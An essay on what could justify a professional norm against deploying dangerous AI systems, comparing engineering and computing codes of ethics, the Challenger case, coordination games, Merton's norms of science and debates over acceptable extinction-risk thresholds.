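# Justifying professional norms for AI researchers: risk, consent, role and consequences

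## What a professional norm is, and which norms AI researchers have now

A professional norm is a standard of conduct that members of an occupation hold one another to because of the work they do. Doctors keep patients' secrets, accountants refuse to sign accounts they know are false, and structural engineers refuse to approve bridges they expect to fall. A code of conduct is a set of such norms that a society, conference or employer has written down and adopted. The main American engineering societies adopted their first codes between 1912 and 1914, after a series of bridge collapses that included the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879 and the Quebec Bridge in 1907. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists, dates its first code to 1966 in its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update*.

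Many people now think AI researchers should refuse to deploy systems that put others in serious danger, much as engineers refuse to sign off on an unsafe bridge. The comparison doesn't establish what would justify this norm. The danger might be enough by itself. Or the reason might be that the people in danger never agreed to it, that a researcher's position carries special duties, or that things go better when everyone in the field follows such a rule. These justifications differ in whom they bind and how much risk they allow, so it matters which of them is sound.

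### How professional norms differ from other rules

Online Ethics Center's *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* distinguishes professional duties from moral requirements that bind everyone, such as being honest, fair and kind. Professional duties are further obligations that arise from professionals' work and from their relations with clients, employers, colleagues and the public. For example, a passer-by who notices a cracked beam has some reason to mention it, but the engineer who inspected the beam has a duty to report it, and other engineers can fault her if she keeps quiet.

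Professional norms can go further than the law, which often lags behind technology, but courts can also strike them down. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) once barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that competing on price would lead engineers to compromise safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not allow a professional association to restrain competition for that reason, and NSPE says it deleted the rule.

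An employer sets company policy and can change it at will, and the policy stops applying to an employee when she resigns. A professional norm still applies when she changes jobs, and it can bring her into conflict with her employer. Customs are weaker than either. For example, AI researchers usually post papers online before peer review, and someone who waits for the journal surprises colleagues but doesn't wrong them. In practice the categories overlap, since some jurisdictions have written parts of engineering codes into licensing law.

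Asking what justifies a code may mean asking why it should exist at all or why it should contain the rules it does. The Supreme Court objected to one rule in the engineers' code, but not to engineers having a code. A harder question is why a code should bind someone who never agreed to it. Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the task force behind the current ACM code, wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that members "have all consented to the Code". That may explain why the code binds members, but nobody has to join ACM to train a model. Researchers at the University of Oxford pointed out in 2016 that AI is so broad a field that the people developing it may have no link to an accredited professional body. ACM's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* (Wolf, 2024) lists a project, under way since June 2023, on applying the code to non-members. Whether anything other than consent could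 make the code binding on them depends on where codes get their authority.

### What the current codes require

The bridge comparison draws on codes like NSPE's, whose first canon requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The rules under that canon are narrower. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers life or property, the engineer must "notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate". The rules require engineers to refuse only when plans don't meet the applicable engineering standards. Engineers may not complete, sign or seal such plans, and if the client insists, they must tell the authorities and "withdraw from further service on the project".

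So engineers must refuse when a design fails to meet a standard, whatever the size of the risk. For bridges, failing a standard and being dangerous mostly go together, because engineers have spent generations building safety margins into their standards. But if a design meets every standard and still worries an engineer, the explicit rules create a duty to notify but not to withdraw. The "paramount" canon could reasonably be read as implying a duty to refuse anyway, but it doesn't specify how much danger is too much.

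Under the code that ACM (2018) adopted, computing professionals must "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm", and whistleblowing may be necessary if their leaders do nothing. If people cannot reliably predict a machine learning system's future risks, the system "requires frequent reassessment of risk" as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". The code's section on security adds that when misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system".

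These two sentences are the closest any of the codes comes to a deployment norm, but neither states a plain duty to refuse. The deployment sentence allows a team to go ahead if it keeps reassessing the risk. It also applies only when risks are unpredictable, however dangerous the system is. A system with a well-measured one-in-five chance of disaster would instead fall under the sentence about predictable harm, under which refusal only "may be" best.

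The ACM code's drafters deliberately preferred "should" to "must", using "should" 76 times and "must" three times in the third draft. They explained in *ACM Code of Ethics* (Communications of the ACM) that principles can conflict, and a professional who "must" obey two conflicting principles violates the code whatever she does. But under the adopted code, anything that might result in major risk "must be reported to appropriate parties", so ACM members have a firmer duty to report a dangerous system than to keep it off the market.

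Gotterbarn has read the code more strongly than this. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), he considers whether a professional should facilitate things that are bad for society and replies, "No, I should not." The reporter took the code to mean that companies should hold some products back when they cannot reduce the ill effects. This is good evidence of the spirit in which the task force wrote, but weaker evidence of a rule about risk, because a product described as "bad for society" has already been judged harmful, while the difficult cases are useful products with a small or disputed chance of doing enormous damage. The code itself leaves the choice to the individual, whose own ethical judgement should be "the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment", so a researcher can cite it to justify either refusing or going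 ahead.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society for the field, adapted the ACM code. It replaced "computing professional" with "AI professional" and kept word for word both sentences about holding a system back. Wolf reports that the International Federation for Information Processing has also adopted the ACM code as its own. The same cautious wording therefore now covers a good part of the organised computing profession.

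NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has a different kind of code, which applies to research submitted to it. NeurIPS expects contributors to "consider whether there are foreseeable situations" in which their technology could harm, injure or kill people. Models with a high risk of misuse "should be released with necessary safeguards", which assumes that they will be released. The organisers flatly reject research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, but they have no such prohibition for dangerous models.

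| Code | Whom it binds | Sanction | Text in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | The society's members | The code names none; US states license engineers separately | Revision of July 2019, unchanged in June 2026 |
| ACM | Members, including members of its special interest groups | From a letter of admonishment to expulsion | Adopted June 2018 |
| AAAI | Members | Discipline up to suspension or expulsion | Adopted January 2019, unchanged in July 2026 |
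| NeurIPS | Submitting authors, programme and organising committees | Organisers may refuse to let the work be presented | Undated; on the conference website in May 2026 |

None of these sanctions would stop a release. The procedures ACM published in 2022 also allowed suspension and a ban from its conferences or publications, and a sanction that went to the full governing council needed votes from three quarters of the council's members. ACM updated the policy in March 2024 and now sends appeals to a separate committee. Wolf counts dozens of meetings about complaints in the year to June 2024 but doesn't break down what the complaints concerned. Still, a researcher whom ACM expels can keep working at the same AI company. By contrast, if an engineer needs a licence to practise, a licensing board can revoke it when the engineer fails to report a danger, even if nobody gets hurt.

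### The deployment norm

The norm that many people want AI researchers to have is stricter than anything in these codes:

> Do not deploy, or help to deploy, an AI system that puts others at serious risk.

Neither ACM nor AAAI defines "deploy", and the word covers several different acts. A company deploys a model internally when its own staff start using it for real work, such as writing code. This can endanger outsiders before any customer has seen the model, for instance if the model has internet access. In a limited release, the company gives access to selected testers or customers and can revoke it. In a public release, anyone can use the model, but it runs on the company's servers, so the company can watch for misuse, fix faults and withdraw it. Releasing open weights means publishing the numbers that a model learned in training, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter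 it, and nobody can recall the copies. ACM's call for frequent reassessment is poorly suited to open weights, because reassessing a system achieves little once no one can act on the result.

The norm applies to all four, but what counts as serious may well differ between them, since a mistake in a limited trial is easier to undo than a mistake with open weights.

"Help to deploy" covers people who do not make the final decision, such as the engineer who prepares the launch or the tester who signs the safety evaluation. It also raises the question of who counts as an AI researcher. AAAI means its code to guide students, "influencers" and anyone who uses AI "in an impactful way", which is too wide for a norm about deployment. A more workable definition covers people who do technical work on building, testing or releasing AI systems, whether in companies, in universities or on their own. It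 includes an academic who publishes a model's weights but not an office worker who uses a chatbot all day. An executive who orders a launch but does no technical work on it is a borderline case. No examination or register marks the boundary, whereas a licence does for some engineers.

"Others" are people who have not chosen to run the risk, and "puts at risk" means that a researcher can break the norm even if no harm follows. For example, an engineer who approves an unsafe bridge does wrong by approving it, even if it never collapses.

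The phrase "serious risk" is less definite. A risk depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The norm as worded does not set an acceptable-risk threshold, which is the highest probability of a given harm at which an action is still considered permissible. Two researchers can therefore both sincerely accept the norm and disagree about nearly every release.

### A release decision

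Suppose a researcher at an AI company must approve or refuse the public release of a new model through the company's own servers. In trials, the model has helped chemists find promising drugs and saved small firms a lot of routine work. She asks the colleagues who know the model best how likely the release is to lead to a catastrophe, an event that kills a very large number of people, most of whom have never used the model. Their answers range from one in a million to one in five. They have all seen the same test results, none of them is careless or dishonest, and no further test before the deadline will settle the question.

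The highest answer is 200,000 times the lowest. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the toll) is one at the low end and 200,000 at the high end. Most people would release a model this useful if the expected toll were one death, but not if it were 200,000.

If she belongs to ACM and AAAI, she has to report what her colleagues told her, since some of them think the risk is major. Because the model's future risks are hard to predict, the company should either reassess them often or not deploy the model, and a launch with monthly reviews would comply. She must also follow her employer's policies unless she has a "compelling ethical justification" for breaking them, and she is still trying to work out whether she has one. The NeurIPS code matters only if she submits a paper about the model. To use the NSPE rule on refusal,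 she would need an engineering standard to judge the model against. Where no standard of care exists, ACM gives computing professionals a duty to see that someone develops one, but this will not help her before the deadline. If she has never joined a professional society, none of the three societies' codes applies to her as a member, and she can rely only on her colleagues' estimates and her own judgement.

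## Where a code of conduct gets its authority

A researcher who has never joined a professional society has not promised to follow its code. The philosopher Michael Davis writes in *Ethics and Engineering* that the engineering profession never accepts "I didn't promise" as a defence, because people commit themselves to the code when they claim to be engineers.

It isn't obvious how claiming a job title could commit anyone to anything. Davis explains the commitment by treating a code as an agreement among practitioners. Others base a code's authority on a bargain with the public, on ordinary morality or, for scientists, on the needs of research. AI researchers have no single professional body and no shared code, so their position seems to depend heavily on which account is right.

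### An agreement among practitioners

Davis's *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991) builds its account around the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986, Robert Lund had to decide whether to approve a launch the next morning (Heinz Luegenbiehl and Davis, *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, a 1992 teaching module). Lund was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the booster segments, and the forecast was close to freezing. The rings had eroded on earlier flights, worst of all on the coldest one, and almost nobody had tested them below 40°F (about 4°C). Lund's engineers unanimously recommended against launching, and he agreed.

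NASA pressed the company to reconsider. Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, looked at the evidence again and decided the rings should hold. Lund repeated his objections, and Mason asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund then approved the launch. A ring failed and all seven astronauts died.

Davis asks what Mason wanted Lund to stop doing. Mason was an engineer himself and had just re-examined the data, so he can hardly have meant that Lund should forget his technical knowledge. Davis concludes that thinking like an engineer includes following the engineers' code, and in particular putting safety first. He then argues that Lund was bound to do so, roughly as follows:

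1. Engineers want to make things that are safe and useful, and each can do this better if the others are trying to do it too.
2. An engineer who puts safety first when others don't can object only personally. Her employer may treat her qualms as a defect and replace her.
3. When engineers generally put safety first, each of them can refuse as an engineer, with a reasonable hope that the employer will defer and that colleagues will help if he doesn't.
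4. Anyone who claims to be an engineer takes advantage of this arrangement.
5. It is unfair to take the advantage and refuse the burden, so someone who claims to be an engineer ought to follow the code.

Davis thinks Lund couldn't use the excuse that his job and Thiokol's future were at stake, since he couldn't accept it from other engineers. Every engineer under pressure can offer a similar excuse, and a code that allowed it would protect nobody.

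In the historical case, though, the engineers and NASA officials disagreed about the evidence as well as about how much safety should count. According to *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* (2000), the officials challenged the engineers' analysis and argued that Thiokol was in effect introducing new launch criteria on the eve of the flight. Davis can still use the case, because in his account Lund changed his mind after Mason's remark and not after seeing new data. But the dispute over evidence makes Lund's position more like that of the researcher with a model to release, whose colleagues have all seen the same test results and still disagree.

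Davis calls a code "a solution to a coordination problem". Whether he is right depends on what people gain by undercutting a careful colleague. Suppose researchers A and B work for rival AI companies, and each can either test a model carefully or cut corners to release it sooner. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the two of them, with A's number first. In an assurance game, each does best by being careful as long as the other is careful too:

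| Assurance game | B tests carefully | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A tests carefully | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A cuts corners | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, being first to market is worth more. Cutting corners while the other person is careful now brings 5 instead of 3, and nothing else changes:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B tests carefully | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A tests carefully | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
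| A cuts corners | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the assurance game, A believes that B will test carefully with probability *p*. Careful testing is then worth 4*p* to A on average. Cutting corners is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so careful testing is better whenever *p* is above two thirds. If A and B each expect the other to cut corners, both will do so, although both would prefer to be careful together. A code that both of them know, and that they have seen other people follow, can raise *p* above two thirds, and then no punishment is needed to make them test carefully.

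In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting corners is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is always more than the 4*p* from careful testing. A gains by cutting corners even if she is certain that B won't. B can reason in the same way, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 4. Shared expectations don't help here, but sanctions can. An expected penalty of more than 1 for cutting corners turns the dilemma into an assurance game, and one of more than 2 makes careful testing the better choice whatever the other person does. The expected penalty is an average over all offenders, so a profession that catches only one in ten needs a penalty of more than 10 just to create the assurance game. Expulsion from ACM is unlikely to be worth that much to someone whose company would gain a lot by releasing first.

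Davis's phrase fits the assurance game, but his reasoning often fits the prisoner's dilemma better. Luegenbiehl and Davis say that without a code, self-interest would lead individual engineers to do what harms everyone overall. Fairness is supposed to prevent this, and it can if a researcher's guilt about letting her colleagues down would outweigh what she would gain by breaking the code. But this works only on people who already care about fairness, and their rivals have to know that they do.

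Lichtenberg (1996), in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?*, adds that the disapproval of one's peers can be a sanction too. Her example is a ban on certain kinds of advertising. Someone who gives up such advertising while competitors continue may lose clients, but a ban that covers everyone puts nobody at a competitive disadvantage. She thinks such a rule probably works once compliance passes some threshold, and in advertising everyone can see who is breaking it. Dangerous AI systems are a harder case because a company can deploy a model internally without outsiders knowing, and because 95% compliance may not be nearly enough if a single release could cause a catastrophe.

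A more basic objection is that practitioners can agree on things that are good for them and bad for everyone else. In a case that ended in 1954, the American Society of Civil Engineers expelled or suspended about 14 members for competing on price for a contract from South Carolina's highway department (ASCE 2007). The code's sanctions solved a prisoner's dilemma among engineers at taxpayers' expense. The Justice Department began to challenge the ban on price bidding in 1971, and ASCE (2020) now describes its record of enforcing such restrictions as "checkered".

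Davis replies that a code binds only if its content is morally permissible. That excludes the worst agreements, but it also means that agreement can't be the only source of a code's authority. The account also describes Lund's wrongdoing oddly. Luegenbiehl and Davis write that he let down the engineers who had built up the practice of putting safety first. Perhaps he did, but he surely wronged the seven astronauts more.

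Competition law also limits what AI companies could agree to. In the 1978 case about the engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation* (2021) discusses, the Supreme Court reasoned that exempting "potentially dangerous goods and services" would amount to repealing the antitrust statute. The Court also allowed that ethical norms may regulate and promote competition. Researchers who hold one another to a standard of careful testing therefore face less legal risk than rival companies that agree to withhold products, and the companies couldn't count on safety as a defence.

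For AI researchers, there may be no agreement to enforce in the first place. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that if engineers didn't generally act as their code requires, it would be "a dead letter", and Lund would have no professional reason to obey it. They count the unanimous recommendation of Lund's own engineers as evidence that engineers do generally follow the code. Similar evidence in AI would be teams regularly advising against releases because of the danger to outsiders, and colleagues elsewhere refusing to take over the work.

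Having several competing codes need not undermine their authority. Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's later book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, complains that judging engineering by its various codes leads to conflicting results. Some early engineering codes did contradict each other. The civil engineers forbade any payment beyond the stated charges for a service, while the electrical engineers allowed payments from suppliers if the client consented. Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that the codes they compare now differ little in what they require, and that engineering may still be becoming a profession. AI researchers could say the same of their own field, but unlike engineers, they don't yet have a common core to draw on when deciding whether to refuse a release.

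### A bargain with society

Another account makes the public a party to the arrangement. In the usual version, because outsiders can't check most expert work, society lets certain occupations govern themselves and gives their members status, good incomes and sometimes the sole right to do the work. Members who accept these privileges owe the public protection in return. This account explains better than Davis's why outsiders are entitled to complain when a professional endangers them. It also makes sense of the antitrust cases, in which the public's representatives refused to accept terms that the engineers had written for themselves.

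The history fits it badly, though. As Luegenbiehl and Davis point out, the code that the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted in 1912 required engineers to treat the client's or employer's interest as their first professional obligation. Their duties to the public amounted to little more than explaining engineering accurately. Early codes also devoted much of their space to how engineers should treat one another. For example, they forbade engineers to supplant a colleague, a rule the public had no reason to want. If engineers had gained their standing by promising to protect the public, we would expect to find that promise in these codes.

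A defender could say that the public renegotiated later, and a 1977 code does require engineers to hold public safety paramount. But Luegenbiehl and Davis object more fundamentally that a demand from society doesn't make something right. Societies have passed laws that required outdated techniques or recognised slavery. Even a real bargain binds people only if its terms are acceptable on other grounds, and most engineers never helped negotiate one.

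AI researchers have been given very few privileges that would oblige them to give something in return. They have no exclusive right to train models, and no board admits them to practice. Some have high salaries and great prestige, but employers and admirers provide those without asking for restraint. The absence of licensing is poor evidence that lawmakers agreed to leave researchers alone on condition that they behaved well, because a legislature that hasn't acted may simply be slow or divided.

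Software engineers came closer to an explicit bargain. ACM and the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) set up a joint committee to establish software engineering as a profession. Davis reports that the committee lasted seven years and that its "permanent" successor ended after little more than a year, following ACM's withdrawal over licensing. Davis doesn't think a profession needs a licence, but the bargain account requires some privilege of that kind. A government could create one by requiring a licensed person to sign off every major release. The public could then set terms, including a threshold for acceptable risk, and anyone who took the licence would have a duty to comply. Until a government does so, the researcher has no professional duty to refuse under this account.

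### Ordinary morality applied to particular work

Perhaps a code needs no agreement, because it only spells out what people in a certain job are already morally required to do. Everyone has a duty not to endanger others carelessly. Bridge designers can endanger others by miscalculating a load, so for them this duty means checking their calculations. Vivian Weil, who founded a centre for professional ethics at the Illinois Institute of Technology, wrote that professional standards "interpret our common morality for the specific details of work".

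This would suit the deployment norm very well. Moral duties don't depend on membership, so an AI researcher who has joined no organization and signed nothing would have the same duty as everyone else. The drafting committee wouldn't need any special authority, because it would be describing duties that already exist.

But engineers' codes seem to require more than ordinary morality does. Luegenbiehl and Davis give the example of a parent who drives a child to school instead of using the bus. The extra car makes a fatal accident slightly more likely, yet nobody thinks the parent has done wrong, because morality lets us give special weight to people close to us. Under ordinary morality alone, Lund could have given some weight to his job and his company's future. The engineers' code is supposed to forbid this. Weil allows for such requirements by saying that professional standards also "go beyond"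 common morality, but then something else has to explain the extra demand.

Lichtenberg observes that a provision everybody agrees with tends to be a platitude, while a specific one is usually controversial. The American Medical Association once declared sexual misconduct in medical practice unethical without saying what counted as misconduct. A doctor could agree and assume that his own behaviour didn't qualify. A later version said that any sexual contact during the doctor–patient relationship is misconduct, which is much harder to evade.

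Like the earlier medical rule, the deployment norm currently sets no threshold for acceptable risk. Making it as definite as the later rule would require adding a threshold, and ordinary morality doesn't obviously supply a number. Morality requires drivers not to endanger each other, but they need a convention to settle which side of the road to use. Once they have one, morality requires them to follow it. A threshold for AI releases may also depend on convention, in which case this account needs some of what Davis's provides.

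### The norms of science

Many AI researchers think of themselves as scientists, and scientists had norms long before they had written codes. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) derived these norms from the goal of science, which he said is to extend certified knowledge, meaning consistent statements about regularities that observation has confirmed. Scientists hold themselves to whatever conduct serves that goal, and Merton grouped their norms under four headings. Universalism means judging a claim by the evidence, whoever makes it. "Communism" means that findings belong to everyone and scientists must publish them. Disinterestedness means not bending one's work to personal advantage, and organised scepticism means withholding belief in a claim until others have tested it.

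The norm of publication is an example of this derivation. Knowledge grows when people can build on each other's results, which they can't do if they have never seen them. So scientists condemn secrecy even when nobody profits from it. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century physicist and chemist who left important discoveries unpublished. Later generations admired his genius and perhaps his modesty, but Aldous Huxley also found him "selfish and anti-social".

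Merton's norms protect the stock of knowledge, but scientists can follow all four and still endanger people outside science. A team that works out how to make a pathogen more contagious, tests the result honestly and publishes the full method has complied with every norm, while keeping the method secret would break one. In a footnote added after the war, Merton remarked that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work, but the essay still lists the same four norms. *Codes of Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry by Davis, gives the more recent example of the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, which commit mathematicians to mathematical truth whether or not it serves the public interest.

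These norms have some bearing on the release decision. Universalism requires the researcher to take an estimate of one in five as seriously from a junior tester as from the head of the laboratory, and organised scepticism requires her to ask how each colleague arrived at a number. But once she has the best estimate she can get, Merton's norms don't determine whether she should release the model. With open weights they may even favour the wrong decision, because publishing a model's weights both shares a scientific result and deploys a system.

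The account is also weaker as a justification than it first appears. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, thinks it far from evident that scientists in Merton's day fully lived up to the norms. Merton had an answer to this sort of doubt. Scientists who belittled enemy research in the First World War accused the enemy's scientists of nationalistic bias, and that accusation makes sense only if people accept the norm. This is good evidence that scientists believe in the norms, but it doesn't show that they are right to believe in them. Norms that exist to serve a goal are worth following only as far as the goal is worth pursuing, and people who might die from a discovery can reasonably ask why knowledge should come first.

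So it matters whether AI researchers are scientists or engineers. Davis (2002) argues in *Do the Professional Ethics of Chemists and Engineers Differ?* that the two professions, though similar, have different ethics and that the differences are important. Many AI researchers do both kinds of work, sometimes in the same week. A person who writes a paper about a model and then prepares the model for customers has moved from work that Merton's norms cover to work that resembles engineering, with no change in job title.

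### Ladd's objection

The philosopher John Ladd thought the search for a code's authority was confused. In *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics* (1980), he argued that each person has to settle ethical questions by her own reasoning, and that an association can't decide them by vote, just as it can't vote an argument valid. A committee's rule is redundant if a member's own reasoning already supports it, and if she obeys it without that support, she is submitting to authority, which may be prudent but isn't ethics. In a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, Ladd says that imposing principles on other people "contradicts the notion of ethics itself", because ethics presumes that they are autonomous.

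Luegenbiehl developed a version of this for engineers in 1983. He argued that an engineer can only submit to rules or defy them, whereas guidelines leave her judgement intact because she has to interpret them. He therefore wanted guides to ethical decision-making to replace binding codes. ACM's drafters seem to have had a similar instinct when they preferred "should" to "must". Luegenbiehl later became less sure that autonomy had to be central, suggesting in *Ethical Autonomy and Engineering* (2004) that engineering ethics may not require it, although stressing it may work best in some societies.

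Davis denies that rules and guidelines differ in this way, because people have to interpret rules too. As he and Luegenbiehl note in their module, "bachelor" means an unmarried man in a marriage statute, but in the instructions for a graduation ceremony it means anyone receiving a bachelor's degree. Nobody can apply either text without thinking about its purpose. A code also doesn't restrict autonomy more than a promise does, and we don't usually say that people who keep promises have stopped thinking for themselves.

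His main reply is to the charge that a code is redundant. What a person should do in good conscience depends on the circumstances, including the conventions other people follow. Without a code, Lund might have concluded in good conscience that he should weigh safety against his employer's wishes. But his engineers were relying on a code, so his conscience should have led him to back them. The code gave him a reason he wouldn't otherwise have had, and he could still recognise it as a reason by his own judgment.

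Lichtenberg adds that we are often content to restrict autonomy, as when we punish murder. She would let a code create a presumption that a professional can override. A professional who breaks an important provision should normally do so openly and explain why. This seems right, and it removes much of the threat that Ladd saw. It does not address his separate worry that codes make people complacent, which the University of Oxford researchers share about codes for AI. They mention Enron, the energy company that collapsed through mismanagement despite an inspiring code of ethics, and warn that people may follow the letter of a safety rule and do nothing more.

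Davis's reply succeeds where a convention exists, but a committee can't create one by publishing a document. A new code for AI researchers would at first be a proposal. Until enough researchers acted on it, Ladd's dilemma would apply almost unchanged, and the code could bind only by restating duties that people already had.

This affects what the researcher can say to her employer. If she refuses to approve the release today, she can appeal to morality and her own judgement, but her company may treat the refusal as a personal scruple and give the decision to someone else. Lund could have told Mason that anyone who wanted a manager's answer shouldn't have hired an engineer. The researcher could say something similar only if other AI researchers were known for refusing in the same circumstances.

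## Whether facts about harm can justify a norm on their own

The researcher with a model to release might think that she doesn't need a profession behind her. If the model could kill a great many people, that seems reason enough to hold it back, whatever other researchers have agreed to do. Her argument would be short:

> This system has probability *p* of causing harm *H*.
>
> Therefore, nobody should deploy it.

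A risk claim is a factual claim about how likely a system is to cause a harm and how large that harm would be. Evidence can support it or count against it. A norm is a claim about what people ought to do, and it doesn't follow from the risk claim alone. Suppose two researchers agree exactly on the probability and size of a harm, but one of them still wants to release the model. He may be reckless, but he hasn't contradicted himself or misread a test result.

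David Hume, in Book III, Part I of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, complained that writers on morality routinely begin with statements about what is the case and then slide into statements about what ought to be. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume wanted them to explain how they had deduced it from premises that don't contain it. Philosophers now call this problem the is–ought gap.

Hume gives the example of an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that eventually overtops the parent tree and kills it. The sapling has destroyed its parent, as a murderous child might, but nobody blames it. Similarly, a volcano could have the same *p* and *H* as an AI model without anyone thinking that it ought not to erupt. The relevant difference seems to be that trees and volcanoes can't choose, but anyone who says this is relying on a moral view about why choice matters, as well as on *p* and *H*.

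The researcher can close the gap with a bridging premise, the value judgement that turns a risk claim into a conclusion about what someone ought to do:

1. This system has probability *p* of causing harm *H*.
2. Nobody should deploy a system that has probability *p* of causing harm *H*.
3. Therefore, nobody should deploy this system.

This argument is valid. Hume thought that judgements like the one in line 2 come from feeling, because when we examine a murder we find only motives, thoughts and actions until we notice our own disapproval. The argument needs line 2 even if he was wrong, because someone who believes moral truths are as objective as arithmetic still has to state the one she is using.

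### When everyone would die

The best reply is that she left line 2 out because people often omit premises that everyone shares. An inspector who says that a bridge will fall under the next lorry, so the police should close it, doesn't add that it is bad for drivers to die. If *H* is the death of everyone on Earth, the premise is about as widely shared as any moral belief. Utilitarians and people who believe in individual rights accept it, and even a complete egoist would, since he would be among the dead. Hume's theory allows for this, because he thought that reasoning can affect what we do by showing us how to get or avoid something we already care about, and here the argument requires only the facts and a desire to go on living.

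Optimists about AI seem to accept the premise too. Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), defended the release of language models while working on safety at OpenAI. He would love an AI to answer the deepest questions in science, but not if the human race would be wiped out immediately afterwards. If you believe AI is likely to destroy humanity, he wrote, "then nothing else is relevant". On this view, both sides agree about values and would have little left to argue about once they settled *p*.

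The reply succeeds when *p* is close to one, and it seems to work for much lower values too. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when it reaches a bridge that is starting to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing all four of you. Almost anyone would say no, and would think it odd to be asked for the moral premise behind the answer.

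Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. He notes that nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, that far more is at stake on both sides, and that the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

The taxi case is easy partly because five minutes matter so little. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack, and waiting for the bridge would give him a 50% chance of dying. Waiting now leads to 0.5 deaths on average, while jumping leads to 0.04 (four people multiplied by 1%). Many people would tell the driver to jump. The jump still has a 1% chance of killing four people, so *p* and *H* haven't changed.

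Agreement about *p* doesn't reliably end the argument over AI either. Häggström puts the current risk of extinction well into double digits. He reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25% in 2023, and Anthropic has continued to build more capable models. The two men may not have meant exactly the same event, but their estimates are close enough to show that they disagree about something else.

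### How high the probability may be

No workable norm can require *p* to be zero. Häggström points out that even crossing a street could set off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. He puts the chance above 10⁻³⁰ and wouldn't object to an AI release with a risk that small, so the acceptable-risk threshold for extinction lies somewhere above that figure.

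Häggström next considers a chance of one in a million. If the harm is the death of all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

He calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product, but he doesn't conclude from the sum alone that the release would be wrong. The sum multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm, much as Blaise Pascal multiplied a small chance by an infinite reward to argue that it is sensible to believe in God. If we always decided by such sums, whoever could describe the largest harm would win every argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁶ people could still live on this planet. If we count them, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Some of his larger estimates allow for settling other galaxies, and with those even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ means an expected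 loss of trillions of lives, which would make even ordinary acts such as crossing the street hard to justify.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has a different doubt about expected deaths. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he explains that they are a good guide when the same kind of risk comes up many times. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, then making belts compulsory will save about 100 people a year, because random variation evens out. Extinction can happen only once, so nothing evens out. A one-in-a-million risk of it means about 8,000 expected deaths, but the actual number would be either zero or the whole population.

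Hansson concludes that we aren't rationally required to judge such cases by expected deaths. This doesn't show that the figure of 8,000 overstates the risk. Two people who agree on every fact about the model can still disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of the end of humanity is worse than 8,000 certain deaths. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than 8 billion separate deaths should regard that chance as worse, while someone who thinks we may ignore very small chances should regard it as better.

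Existing proposals for risk limits don't settle which risks are acceptable. Hansson reports that the proposed limits for lethal risks are usually one in 100,000 or one in a million, and seldom more than one in 10,000, but he warns that people's acceptance of these levels doesn't make them acceptable. The limits are also poorly suited to extinction risks. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would just meet the one-in-a-million limit, as would a pollutant that was practically certain to kill 8,000 people at random around the world. Each person's risk of dying is about the same in both cases, but whether we should treat the cases alike is a moral question.

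Aaronson simply declares a threshold. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and says his own "might be as high as 0.02". A risk of 0.02 is 20,000 times the one-in-a-million risk that troubled Häggström, and it amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström doesn't give an exact threshold, saying only that his is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk.

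Häggström presents Aaronson's 2% as the extinction risk below which Aaronson wouldn't want to halt AI development. Aaronson's original statement is narrower, because it gives the risk he would accept in exchange for a particular benefit. Other readers mistook the 2% for an estimate of the danger, and Aaronson corrected them in a later post. He then gave an estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. Because the threshold reflects his values rather than his beliefs about the danger, he could change either figure without changing the other.

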